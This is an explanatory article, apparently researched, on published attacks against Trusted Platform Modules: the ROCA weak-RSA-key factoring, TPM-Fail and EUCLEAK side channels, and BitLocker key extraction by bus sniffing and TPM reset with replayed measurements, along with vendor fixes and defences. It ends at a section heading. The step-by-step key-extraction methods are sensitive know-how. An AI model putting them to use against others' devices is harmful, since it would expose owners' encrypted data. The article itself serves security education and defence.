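# Attacks on Trusted Platform Modules: ROCA, TPM-Fail, bus sniffing and faulTPM

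## What does a TPM protect, and against whom?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) generates and protects a computer's cryptographic keys and records what software the computer booted. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, while others are programs running on a small security processor inside the main one. Windows 11 has required a TPM since its release in October 2021, so most owners of a recent PC have one, and many unknowingly rely on it whenever the machine unlocks its encrypted disk. Engineers call a TPM a root of trust because every other security check assumes that it works correctly. Since 2017, researchers have broken commercially available TPMs by exploiting weak RSA keys, measuring how long signatures take, intercepting signals on the wires between the TPM and the processor, and inducing faults in the processor itself.

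A TPM contains a random number generator, creates keys, and signs or decrypts with them on request without releasing the private halves. The storage root key encrypts other keys, so they can be stored on an ordinary disk but are useless without that TPM. The endorsement key identifies the individual TPM. According to Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, the private half of either key never leaves the TPM.

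### Specification, product, certificate

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, writes the TPM specification but makes no TPMs. It released version 2.0 in October 2014, and the revision of March 2026 added algorithms meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. A library document defines everything a TPM can do, and a companion profile adapts it to PCs. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton make chips that follow these documents, while AMD and Intel supply TPMs as firmware for their processors. The Group also publishes reference code, a working implementation that vendors may copy into their products.

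Manufacturers do most of the checking that their products match the specification. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Certified Products* list includes only products that their manufacturers have tested. Members run an automated test suite and submit the results. The Trusted Computing Group confirms that the results show a pass, but does not validate the test run against the product.

Licensed outside laboratories evaluate TPMs under Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing products against written security requirements. Trusted Computing Group's *Certification* (2015) sets the required level for a TPM at "EAL4+ Moderate", measured against requirements that the Group wrote. The EAL scale runs from 1 to 7 and grades how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how strong the product is. "Moderate" refers to the skill and resources of the attacker that the evaluators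 assumed.

Government buyers in the United States and Canada also look for a certificate under the FIPS 140 standards for cryptographic modules. Most of the literature on TPMs refers to FIPS 140-2, which has just run out. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) gives 21 September 2026 as the date its certificates move to "Historical" status. FIPS 140-3 replaces it, though NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* still supports buying and using the older modules for existing systems. Neither scheme guarantees security, and attackers have recovered private keys from certified chips without opening the machine.

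### A measured boot, step by step

The record of what a computer booted sits in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register, and the TPM then computes

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the measurement is the hash of some piece of code or configuration, and || means joining the two strings end to end.

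When the machine starts, the registers that track the boot hold zero. The first piece of firmware hashes the next component, sends the hash to the TPM, and only then runs that component, which does the same for its successor. After three stages with hashes m1, m2 and m3, a register that received all three holds H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3). Changing one byte of the second stage changes m2 and every register value computed from it. Malicious code that has already been measured cannot restore the original value, because it would need to find an input that hashes to that value, which a sound hash function makes infeasible.

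The TPM does not check whether the software being measured is safe, so it records the hash of a rootkit just as it records the hash of Windows. It also cannot observe the boot directly and hashes whatever it is sent. The scheme therefore depends on the first piece of firmware being trustworthy and on the registers returning to zero only when the whole machine restarts.

Sealing uses this record to protect a secret, encrypting it so that only one TPM can release it, and only under set conditions. The sealed object can be stored on the disk without further protection. When software requests the secret, the TPM compares its current PCRs with the values in the object's policy and releases the secret only if they match. A policy can also require a PIN or passphrase, and it can combine conditions with "and" and "or".

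### BitLocker's chain of keys

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, uses the TPM to protect its keys, as Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) describe in *faulTPM*. A disk key encrypts the data, and a volume master key encrypts the disk key. The TPM seals the volume master key, and BitLocker stores the sealed copy in an unencrypted part of the volume, beside another copy that the user's recovery key can open. Having a separate volume master key lets a user change a PIN or add a new way of unlocking without re-encrypting the whole disk.

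By default, BitLocker seals the volume master key to two registers, PCR 7 and PCR 11 (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025, *Not Discrete Enough*). PCR 7 reflects the configuration of Secure Boot, the firmware's check that boot software carries an accepted signature. BitLocker seals the key to a PCR 11 value of zero, and the Windows boot manager changes that value before it passes control to anything else, so a program that starts later cannot unseal the key again. Jacob and colleagues describe a different set, PCRs 0, 2, 4 and 11, which ties the key more closely to the particular firmware and boot loader.

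In TPM-only mode, the TPM checks only the registers. If they match, it releases the volume master key and Windows starts, without the user noticing the check. Because this happens before anyone has proved who they are, a thief who turns on the computer also triggers the key's release, and the login screen is then the barrier between the thief and the files. TPM+PIN mode asks for a PIN before Windows loads, and the TPM releases the key only if both the PIN and the registers are correct.

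A computer could try all million six-digit PINs in moments if the TPM's lockout didn't limit guesses. Windows configures a TPM 2.0 to lock after 32 failures and to reduce the failure count by one every ten minutes, so after an initial burst an attacker gets one guess per ten minutes. Trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs then takes about 69 days, and trying all six-digit PINs takes about 19 years. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) gives these as the worst-case figures for Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs respectively. It also reports a slower setting on two Intel laptops, which allowed one guess every two hours. The failure count covers the whole TPM rather than each key, and a correct PIN does not reset it, because otherwise an attacker could create a key with a known PIN and use it to clear the count. The lockout only works if the count is kept when the power goes off, so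 its security depends on where the count is stored.

### Convincing someone else

Attestation is a TPM's signed statement about the state of its machine, which can be checked remotely. For example, a company's server might check that a laptop booted approved software before admitting it to the network. The server must first verify that it is communicating with a real TPM. The manufacturer has certified the TPM's endorsement key, so the server encrypts a secret to that key and ties it to a second key presented by the laptop, called the attestation key. Only a TPM that holds both keys should be able to recover the secret.

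From then on, the server can rely on signatures by the attestation key. It sends a fresh random value, and the TPM signs that value together with its PCR contents, so the laptop cannot replay an old answer. The laptop also sends its boot log, a list of components and their hashes. The server runs the log through the extend formula and compares the result with the signed PCR values, which will not match if the log leaves out a rootkit. A certification authority can use a similar exchange to confirm that a private key is inside a TPM before issuing a certificate for that key.

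### Two places to put a TPM

Discrete and firmware TPMs offer software the same functions but differ in their physical arrangement. Most attacks on TPMs since 2017 depend on that arrangement.

| | Discrete TPM | Firmware TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | A separate chip on the motherboard | A security coprocessor inside the main processor package |
| Where lasting state is stored | Memory inside the TPM chip | The motherboard's flash chip, under encryption and integrity checks with keys unique to the device |
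| Wires within an attacker's reach | The bus that carries TPM commands and replies | The bus to the flash chip; TPM traffic stays inside the package |

A discrete TPM, the type traditionally used in business laptops, has hardware designed to resist tampering. Its weak point is the exposed bus. A firmware TPM has no such bus, and it costs the computer maker almost nothing because it runs on a coprocessor that is already there. But its security depends on that coprocessor, which also does other jobs and runs other software. Its saved state is also stored outside the chip package, where someone with physical access can copy it even if they can't read it.

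Microsoft has tried a variation called Pluton, a security core that it designed and that chip makers build into their processors. Pluton can act as a firmware TPM, but Werling and colleagues noticed that Microsoft updated its documentation in July 2026 to say it is phasing out that role on AMD and Qualcomm processors.

### Four attackers

Whether a TPM is secure depends on who is attacking it. A remote attacker has the least to work with, seeing only public keys, signatures and perhaps how long the TPM takes to reply. Tamper-resistant packaging and PIN lockout don't help against this attacker, so security depends on whether the TPM generated its keys well and whether its calculations leak information about them.

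Malware with administrator rights can send the TPM commands. The TPM cannot stop it from using keys that need no PIN, and disk encryption does not keep it out because Windows has already unlocked the disk. The TPM should prevent the malware from stealing the keys themselves, so that its access ends when the owner cleans the machine. It should also expose malware that modifies the boot chain, because the PCR values will differ at the next start.

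Both protections assume that the TPM's own code is free of exploitable bugs, and many TPMs share code. Quarkslab's *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code* traced two flaws, disclosed in 2023, to a single routine in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code. In one, the routine miscounted the space left in a buffer, so a crafted command could write two bytes past the end. Microsoft's Hyper-V, VMware Workstation, the libtpms library and a Nuvoton chip all inherited the flaws. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* warned that an attacker might run code inside the TPM, undetected by the rest of the machine, although Microsoft found no reliable way to do so with two bytes. A further flaw, an out-of-bounds read, followed in June 2025. CERT/CC's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) lists AMD, Infineon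 and Qualcomm as affected and the status of most other vendors as unknown.

Two more flaws became public in August 2026. One is a timing leak in RSA decryption, and the other is a memory-reuse bug. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) explains that an attacker can use the memory-reuse bug to make a TPM certify a key that it does not hold. That bug was in every revision of the reference code up to the 2025 revision, according to Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026). AMD has confirmed both flaws in its own TPMs. Fixes spread slowly because the TPM vendor has to supply new firmware and the computer maker usually has to supply a way to install it.

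Most buyers have a thief in mind as the attacker. Jacob and colleagues consider someone with prolonged access to a lost or stolen laptop, such as one belonging to a journalist with sources to protect. The thief can open the case, attach equipment to the board and take as long as needed. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* recommends TPM-only mode against an opportunist with little skill, and TPM+PIN, preferably with a PIN that contains letters as well as digits, against a skilled attacker with plenty of time. It acknowledges that on some systems an attacker can get past TPM-only mode with some soldering at "a reasonable cost".

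The last possible attacker is the machine's owner. Disk encryption uses the TPM to protect the owner, but attestation can use it to protect a distant verifier from an owner who wants to misreport the machine's state. An owner has everything that the thief has, plus the passwords, administrator rights and the option of buying a second machine to practise on. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overcoming attacks against the data center with trusted computing methodology* considers an attacker who places a device between the processor and the TPM, and accepts that the TPM may then attest to the integrity of fraudulent code. The certification bug of 2026 is particularly useful to an owner, who already has the privileged access it requires.

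Some proposals for governing AI would put data centre owners in this position by having AI chips report on their own use or limit it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that would monitor an AI chip's work and could enforce rules such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. The guarantee processor is similar to a TPM but has a harder task, because it would have to observe the work and be able to stop it, whereas a TPM records the hashes it receives. The design also calls for a tamper-resistant enclosure around the hardware, since the owner would have physical possession of the chip while it was in service.

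## How did ROCA and TPM-Fail recover private keys without opening the machine?

ROCA and TPM-Fail recovered TPMs' private keys from limited information that a remote attacker can observe. ROCA, published in 2017, needs only a public key generated by an affected Infineon chip. TPM-Fail, published in 2019, needs signatures from certain Intel or STMicroelectronics TPMs and the time each signature took to generate. Both attacks use lattice reduction, a method of finding short vectors in a regular grid of points, to recover a whole secret from partial knowledge of it.

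### Infineon's shortcut to large primes

An RSA key is made from two large secret primes, p and q. Their product N is public, along with an exponent e. The private exponent is the inverse of e modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), so anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute the private exponent. If p and q are random and N is 2048 bits long, no known method can factor N in a practical time on an ordinary computer.

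The usual way to find a prime is to pick a random number, test it, and try again if it fails. That is slow on a small security chip. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, discovered that Infineon's library built its primes from a formula instead:

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed product of the first several primes (126 of them for a 2048-bit key), and the chip chose only k and a at random. Since 65537 has no factor in common with M, a number of this form is never divisible by any of those small primes, so fewer candidates fail the primality test. Without access to the library's code, the researchers worked out the formula from statistical oddities in keys they had generated on Infineon smartcards and exported.

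Infineon's formula gives each prime in a 2048-bit key only about 309 random bits, when it should have close to 1,000. Each prime is 1,024 bits long and M takes up 971 of them, so k has about 53 bits. The exponent a contributes roughly 256 more. Guessing 309 bits is infeasible, but the attack doesn't require it because the formula also gives the primes a known structure.

### A mark on the public key

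A small M shows how the structure carries over to N. Let M = 2·3·5·7 = 210. Dividing 65537 by 210 leaves 17, and the powers of 17 modulo 210 take only twelve values: 17, 79, 83, 151, 47, 169, 143, 121, 167, 109, 173 and 1. An ordinary large prime divided by 210 can leave any of 48 remainders.

Suppose the chip picks k = 2 and a = 2 for the first prime, which gives 2·210 + 79 = 499, and k = 1 and a = 5 for the second, which gives 210 + 47 = 257. Then N = 499·257 = 128,243, which leaves a remainder of 143 when divided by 210. That remainder is on the list as the one for 17^7, because multiplying the primes adds their exponents, 2 and 5. Anyone who knows N can do this check. A modulus that left a remainder of 11 could not have come from the formula.

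With M = 210, one ordinary key in four would pass by accident. With the M that Infineon used for 512-bit keys, the chance is about 1 in 2^154. Nemec and colleagues tested a million keys from the OpenSSL library and three million from Infineon's, with no false positives or false negatives. The test takes microseconds, so owners can easily check their keys and attackers can pick weak ones out of a public directory.

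### From part of a prime to all of it

The cryptographer Don Coppersmith showed how to factor N when half the bits of one prime are known. If the attacker guesses a correctly, they can compute r = 65537^a mod M, and the only unknown in p = k·M + r is the small number k.

The polynomial f(x) = M·x + r equals p when x = k, and the attacker knows that p divides both f(k) and N. Multiplying powers of f by powers of N gives a family of polynomials whose values at k are all multiples of p^m, for some chosen m. Adding or subtracting members of the family preserves that property. The coefficients of these polynomials define a lattice, and lattice reduction finds a combination g with small coefficients. Because k is also small, g(k) is smaller than p^m in absolute value. The only such multiple of p^m is zero, so g(k) = 0, and the attacker can find k with standard algebra. If the guess of a was wrong,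 the method doesn't produce a prime factor of N, and the attacker tries the next guess.

With the full M, a 2048-bit key requires about 2^255 guesses, which is too many to try. But Coppersmith's method needs only 512 bits of p, and M gives 971, so the attack replaces M with a smaller divisor, M′. In the toy example, dropping the factor 7 leaves M′ = 30, and the prime 499 becomes 16·30 + 19. The unknown multiplier grows from 2 to 16, but powers of 65537 leave only four remainders modulo 30, so there are four guesses instead of twelve. For a real 2048-bit key, a 553-bit M′ reduces the number of guesses to about 2^34.

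| RSA key length | Guesses with M | Guesses with M′ | Worst case on one processor core | Worst-case price of rented computing, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 2^134 | 2^29 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 2^255 | 2^34 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 2^255 | 2^99 | 2.8 × 10^25 years | Out of reach |
| 4096 bits | 2^434 | 2^55 | 1.3 billion years | Out of reach |

The average computing time is half the worst case, and the work can be split between machines, so a thousand cores would factor any affected 2048-bit key within about seven weeks. The 3072-bit keys are harder to factor than the 4096-bit ones because Infineon used the same M for them as for 2048-bit keys. That M is smaller relative to the longer prime, so the attack has less room to reduce it.

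The researchers factored randomly chosen 1024-bit keys. For 2048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on a card, exported the private halves to identify the 24 that would be quickest to factor, and factored each of those within a week. The $40,305 figure is therefore an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one, because the attack consists of nearly identical guesses and they had measured how long a guess takes.

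### Laptops, identity cards and the limits of a patch

Of the 41 laptop models that Nemec and colleagues tested, ten had TPMs that produced weak keys, including every tested model from 2013 or later with an Infineon chip. Factoring a TPM's storage root key exposes every key encrypted with it. The researchers reasoned that a thief could then decrypt BitLocker's sealed key from a stolen laptop in TPM+PIN mode without the PIN. The lockout would not prevent this, because the thief would no longer need to query the TPM. They did not test this attack, citing BitLocker's proprietary format and the cost of factoring the key.

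They also warned that factoring an endorsement key would let an attacker pass off a key made in software as one held in a TPM. That danger now looks smaller. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) had only two endorsement keys from affected Infineon TPMs to examine, but found no ROCA mark on either, probably because Infineon had generated them on other equipment at the factory and loaded them into the chips.

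The same library ran in smartcards and login tokens. Estonia was the largest case the researchers could measure, because the country publishes its citizens' public keys. In a random sample of about 130,000 citizens, 55% had weak keys on their identity cards, and so did all 4,414 e-residents sampled. Estonians use these keys to file taxes, run companies and vote, and someone who factored one could impersonate its owner. Factoring a key cost up to $40,000, so the attack threatened selected people more than the whole population. The public notice, *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), put the confirmed total at about 760,000 weak keys across all uses and suggested that the true number might be hundreds of times larger.

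Infineon learned of the flaw in February 2017, and Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates by the time it became public in October. Many smartcards could not be updated because they keep the library in read-only memory. On a TPM, new firmware changed how the chip generated new keys but did not change existing ones, so owners also had to create new keys and use them to protect again whatever the old ones had protected. The storage root key is easy to overlook because a TPM replaces it only when someone takes ownership of the module again.

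Another workaround was to switch to elliptic-curve keys, which the Infineon library generated securely. These keys don't depend on secret primes, but each signature requires a new secret number.

### Nonces that start with zeros

ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme, works with a private key d and a public number n, which is 256 bits long on the curve that most TPMs use. For each signature the signer draws a random nonce k and uses the curve to compute a number r from it. With z as the hash of the message, the signer then computes

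s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

and publishes r and s. Rearranged, the equation gives d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n, so a single known nonce reveals the private key. Knowing a few bits of many nonces is also enough.

In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues timed signing on TPMs from four manufacturers. The slow step is computing r, in which the TPM works through the bits of the nonce k. The STMicroelectronics chip skipped leading zeros in the nonce, and each one saved about 200,000 ticks of the laptop's processor clock out of some 87 million. Intel's firmware TPM processed the nonce four bits at a time, so its signing times fell into separate clusters for nonces beginning with no zeros, four, eight or twelve. Such differences are easy to measure from outside because TPMs are slow, with Intel's taking about 130 milliseconds per signature.

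An attacker keeps only the fast signatures, whose nonces are probably short. For each of them the signing equation becomes

k_i = u_i·d + v_i mod n, where u_i = r_i/s_i and v_i = z_i/s_i

and the attacker can compute u_i and v_i from public information. Putting a wrong value of d into these equations gives results scattered over the whole range up to n. The right one makes every result small. If each nonce starts with eight zeros, each signature supplies eight bits of evidence about a 256-bit key, so a little over 32 signatures should single out one d.

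Nobody can try every d, so the attacker builds a lattice from the values of u_i, v_i and n. It contains the point

(k_1, k_2, …, k_t, K·d/n, K)

where t is the number of signatures and K is the upper limit on the short nonces. All the coordinates are small compared with n, which puts this point unusually close to the origin, where lattice reduction can find it. The second-to-last coordinate gives d. The calculation took two or three seconds with about 30 signatures and about a minute with 70, so nearly all of the attack time went on collecting signatures.

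Moghimi and colleagues needed 78 signatures whose nonces began with four zero bits to recover the key from Intel's TPM 92% of the time. One nonce in 16 starts that way, so they had to collect about 1,248 signatures in all. Using only nonces with eight leading zeros reduced the useful signatures to about 34 but raised the total to nearly 9,000, because such nonces are sixteen times rarer.

| TPM | Attacker's position | Signatures needed | Collection time |
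|---|---|---|---|
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator on the machine | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | Ordinary user on the machine | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM | VPN client on a local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |
| STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator on the machine | 39,980 | 80 minutes |

According to the paper's abstract, the fastest attack needs about 1,300 signatures and takes under two minutes. But at the 385 signatures a minute that the researchers recorded, collecting 1,300 takes a little over three minutes.

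The network attack targeted a virtual private network server that ran strongSwan and used Intel's TPM to prove its identity to clients. A malicious client repeatedly connected, timed the signed reply and disconnected. An attacker who recovered the key could pose as the server. The client and server were connected through one fast switch, so the experiment did not measure the noise that a route across the internet would add. The figure of 44,032 is also an estimate, scaled down from roughly 198,000 collected signatures.

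The researchers recovered keys over the network only from Intel's TPM. In their conclusion they describe remote key extraction from a certified device, but they attacked the certified STMicroelectronics chip only with administrator rights. Still, a TPM is supposed to protect its keys even from malware with those rights.

The fix is code that takes the same time whatever the nonce. Intel, which had been using an outdated version of its own cryptographic library, issued new firmware in November 2019, nine months after the researchers reported the flaw. STMicroelectronics gave the researchers a corrected chip, which resisted the attack when they tested it in September 2019. The company also offers certified firmware updates for its affected TPMs, according to its *Information on ECDSA signature generation*. An operating system could instead pad every TPM reply to a fixed delay, but this requires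 knowing the longest time each model might take.

### What the certificates had covered

Infineon's library had passed evaluation under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, in some products at EAL5+, a level above the one required for TPMs. Nemec and colleagues report that Infineon supplied only compiled code, even for certification. But a statistical test on a large enough batch of keys the library generated would have revealed the flaw.

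The STMicroelectronics chip was also certified under both schemes. Its Common Criteria requirements explicitly included resistance to timing attacks, but the evaluators approved it despite its timing weakness. Moghimi and colleagues called for a process that keeps testing products as attacks improve. Intel's firmware TPM had no certificate. Svenda and colleagues found 85 certification documents for TPM 2.0 products, none of which covered a firmware TPM from Intel or AMD. The documents they read closely did not mention changes made to the cryptographic code after earlier vulnerabilities.

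### Later tests

Svenda and colleagues collected data from 78 TPM firmware versions made by Infineon, Nuvoton, STMicroelectronics, AMD, Intel and Microsoft, and examined the elliptic-curve signatures of 45 of them. In three Intel versions, the last 32 bits of every ECDSA nonce were the same. Each signature therefore leaks 32 bits, so nine signatures are enough to recover the private key without timing measurements. New firmware can't protect a key that has already signed nine times, because anyone who kept those signatures can still use them to recover it. Later Intel versions don't have the flaw, but Intel never announced it, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fixed it knowingly.

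They also found that Nuvoton TPM firmware leaked timing information in key generation and in two signature schemes other than ECDSA. Moghimi's group had tested a chip with the same firmware in 2019 and found that its ECDSA signing took constant time. Nuvoton's security notices mentioned none of the leaks. The researchers found similar omissions at several vendors, so an administrator who relies on the notices may wrongly conclude that a machine is safe. A similar timing leak, in RSA decryption, became public in August 2026.

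The 2019 tests had shown that Infineon's signing time varied, but not in a way that the researchers could exploit. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) examined a different step, the calculation of k⁻¹. Infineon's code used a version of Euclid's algorithm whose steps vary in length with the numbers involved. The code first disguised the nonce by multiplying it by a random 32-bit number, but an attacker can try every possible 32-bit number. An attacker who holds a probe near the chip for a few minutes can record its electromagnetic emissions, work out the disguised nonce, and from that find the nonce and the key.

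Unlike ROCA and TPM-Fail, EUCLEAK needs physical access. Roche carried out the full attack on a YubiKey 5Ci login token and a Feitian smartcard. He observed the same leak on an Infineon TPM but did not extract a key. NinjaLab, Roche's company, nevertheless lists all Infineon TPMs then in existence as affected, on the grounds that they share the library. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work at the security firm NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

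To remedy the flaw, Infineon made the random multiplier as long as the nonce. Germany's federal security office, the BSI, told heise online for its article *EUCLEAK* that it had certified three Infineon TPMs with corrected software in 2024. One of those certificates, which the BSI (2024) issued that October, was the product's fifth recertification.

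## Why can a disk key be taken from a discrete TPM?

In BitLocker's TPM-only mode, the TPM releases the volume master key every time the laptop starts normally, so a thief does not have to break the TPM to get the key. A TPM cannot decrypt a whole disk, so it has to send the key to the processor. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key crosses wires on the motherboard, and Windows does not have the TPM encrypt it first. The thief can record the key on those wires, or restart the TPM alone and make it release the key to another operating system.

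### Listening on the bus

Older laptops often connect the TPM through a bus called LPC, while newer ones mostly use one called SPI. An attacker can listen to the bus by attaching a logic analyzer, which records the signals on several wires at once, and switching the machine on. Listening does not alter the boot software, so the PCRs match and the TPM releases the key. BitLocker's key format is public, and a short program can find the key in the recording by the fixed pattern in front of it. The attacker can then decrypt a copy of the disk on another computer.

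Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) demonstrated this on two machines, an HP laptop board with the older TPM 1.2 and a Microsoft Surface Pro 3 with a TPM 2.0. The engineer Hector Martin had already read a BitLocker key from a TPM 1.2. On the HP board, Pulse Security's logic analyzer had too little memory to record the whole boot, so the firm used a programmable circuit board costing about NZ$40 for the Surface. The equipment was cheap, but the work involved soldering wires to the TPM and further damaging an already faulty screen to reach the chip.

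Nurmi (2020) published the first attack of this kind on SPI, using a Dell Latitude E5470. The TPM's contacts were too small for ordinary probes, but the computer's firmware chip shared the bus and had larger ones. Nurmi clipped probes to that chip without soldering and recorded the key in under a minute. NVISO's *wake up and smell the bitlocker keys* (2024) repeated the attack on the same model running Windows 11, with an analyzer that cost about €300. NVISO estimated that the whole attack would rarely take more than a few hours. It also warned that an attacker who can write to the disk could alter Windows, steal the credentials stored there and use them to enter the owner's company network.

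The fastest published demonstration took 43 seconds and used less than $10 of parts. *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) describes how a researcher known as stacksmashing tested Microsoft's statement that an attacker would need skill and lengthy access. The target was a ThinkPad X1 Carbon, then about ten years old, on which Lenovo had left an unused connector position wired to the bus. Stacksmashing built a small board around a Raspberry Pi Pico, a cheap hobbyist microcontroller, with spring-loaded contacts that fitted the connector position. The 43 seconds do not include designing the board or copying the disk.

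Equipment prices have not fallen steadily. Pulse Security's equipment already cost less than US$30 (NZ$40), and Wavestone's *BitLocker Overview* (2026) still prices a set of probes and an analyzer at €140. The larger change is that an attacker can now prepare a tool for one laptop model and use it on any laptop of that model in under a minute.

Newer laptops are exposed too. Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker key sniffing is still possible on modern Windows 11 laptops* reported that the security specialist Stu Kennedy had taken the key from a 2023 Lenovo X1 Carbon Gen 11. Kennedy has published instructions for doing this on seven modern laptops. errno.fr's *Privescing a Laptop with BitLocker + PIN* found a discrete TPM on an SPI bus in HP's ProBook 4 G1, hidden on the far side of the motherboard.

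Hardening the rest of the machine does not protect the key. *tpm sniffing* describes how the security firm Dolos Group tested a laptop with Secure Boot, a firmware password and locked-down USB ports. The laptop started Windows without asking the user for anything, so its disk key still crossed the bus unencrypted. *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets* (Wetzels, 2022) examined five ways of unlocking an encrypted Linux disk with a TPM and found that none encrypted the key on the bus and only one required a PIN by default.

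Wetzels also warns that the attack is harder in the field than in a laboratory. The contacts may be under a fan or on the back of the board, and an intruder who wants to go unnoticed has to reassemble the laptop in working order. These obstacles matter less to a thief who keeps the machine.

### Restarting only the TPM

PCRs should return to zero only when the whole machine restarts, but in July 2004 Bernhard Kauer discovered that software could reset a version 1.1 TPM by setting one bit in a control register, while the rest of the computer kept running. An attacker could then rebuild any PCR value by sending the TPM the right measurements.

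Werling and colleagues, at the Technical University of Berlin, reproduced the attack on two Windows 11 machines with TPM 2.0 chips. They presented the work at a workshop of the ACSAC security conference in 2025 and posted it online in August 2026. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker starts the target from a USB stick containing Linux. Secure Boot allows this because Microsoft signs the boot loaders of common Linux distributions. The TPM records that Linux has started, so it will not yet release the disk key.
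2. With Linux running, the attacker resets the TPM by briefly interrupting its power or grounding a reset line. The PCRs return to zero.
3. The attacker's software sends the TPM the measurements that a normal Windows start would have produced.
4. The software asks for the volume master key, and the TPM releases it because the PCRs match.

The third step is possible because the measurements are not secret. Suppose the firmware sends measurements m1 and m2 to PCR 7 on every start, and then m_L if it is about to run Linux or m_W if it is about to run Windows. After the Linux start the register holds

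H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m_L)

and BitLocker expects the same expression with m_W at the end. Linux can read m1 and m2 from the firmware's boot log. The attacker can compute m_W, which is the hash of a short record containing a Microsoft certificate that anyone can download. Sending m1, m2 and m_W to the freshly reset TPM produces exactly the value that BitLocker expects. PCR 11 is still zero, as BitLocker requires, because the Windows boot manager has not run.

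The two machines were a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 laptop and a desktop with an ASRock B850 Pro motherboard. Each attack needed less than ten minutes of physical access and jumper cables costing at most $5, and gave the researchers full read and write access to the Windows disk. They also confirmed that the method works against Linux disk encryption. They argue that a firmware password that blocks booting from USB is a weak defence, because an attacker can often clear it with a jumper on the motherboard or exploit a firmware bug that takes effect before the password prompt.

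Werling and colleagues consider the reset attack easier than listening because the attacker has to reach only one wire and can do the rest in software. The Trusted Computing Group, by contrast, holds that passive attacks usually take less effort. Finding the wire in the ThinkPad required circuit diagrams from the internet, and listening was still much faster, at 43 seconds compared with ten minutes. The reset attack was also tested on only two machines, both with the same model of Infineon TPM. Some motherboards may restart the whole computer whenever the TPM resets, which would block the attack, and two machines are too few to show how common such boards are.

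An attacker may not need to tap the bus. In 2018, Han and colleagues forged PCR values by exploiting how computers go to sleep, and a 2024 attack by Hacky Solutions reset discrete TPMs through software alone.

### Encrypting the traffic

TPM 2.0 can encrypt the sensitive part of a command or reply. The computer chooses a random value, encrypts it to a public key held by the TPM, and sends it across the bus. Both sides derive a session key from that value, and the TPM uses the session key to encrypt the secret before sending it. Someone listening on the bus can then see which commands are sent but can't read the disk key. Pulse Security, Nurmi and NVISO noted that BitLocker does not use this feature.

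The processor must also verify that the public key belongs to the real TPM, since a device inserted into the bus could offer its own key and read everything. Wetzels, crediting the researcher Trammell Hudson, points out that this is hard when the processor has nowhere of its own to store a secret. *TPM Security*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the kernel protects its own exchanges with the TPM using a method that can also reveal a TPM reset. In the Berlin attack, however, the machine was running the attacker's kernel, so the attacker could switch this protection off.

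For the same reason, encryption does not prevent the reset attack. The attacker's Linux system is at the processor's end of the bus, so it can open an encrypted session with the TPM, request the key and decrypt the reply.

The Trusted Computing Group's *CPU to TPM Bus Protection Guidance* (2023) says that the TPM's existing features can prevent eavesdropping on the bus, but that active attacks require additional protection. In one of its examples, a thief moves the TPM to another computer and replays the measurements there. The proposed defence gives each computer its own secret, which only its trusted firmware can read. At every start, the firmware sends this secret in encrypted form to the TPM, which releases the disk key only after receiving it. Werling and colleagues object that the guidance does not address a reset on the original machine.

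The Trusted Computing Group has since addressed that case for servers, whose TPM and processor may sit on separate, removable modules. *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers*, a talk at the firmware conference OSFC, estimated that an attacker could compromise a modern server's TPM with less than $30 of equipment. The Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026) proposes that the firmware leave a marker in the TPM early in boot. A reset erases the marker, and recreating it requires a key that the firmware gives up access to before the operating system starts. If the marker is missing, a remote server checking the machine can detect that the TPM restarted separately.

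This defence requires both the remote server and a root of trust inside the processor package. The Group's first preference is to keep the boot measurements in that root of trust, where nobody can reach them from the bus. The document is a draft for public comment, and it warns manufacturers not to design products from it yet.

In March, HP (2026) announced TPM Guard, a laptop product it described as the first hardware solution to TPM bus attacks. According to Techstrong IT (2026), it encrypts the link between the TPM and the processor and ties the TPM to its machine, so the chip stops working if someone removes it. That should defeat both listening on the link and moving the chip. To defeat the Berlin attack too, it would have to stop a thief's own operating system from using the link after a reset. ITPro's *It's not a good look for the PC ecosystem as a whole* reports that HP wants the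 design to become an industry standard.

### Asking for a PIN

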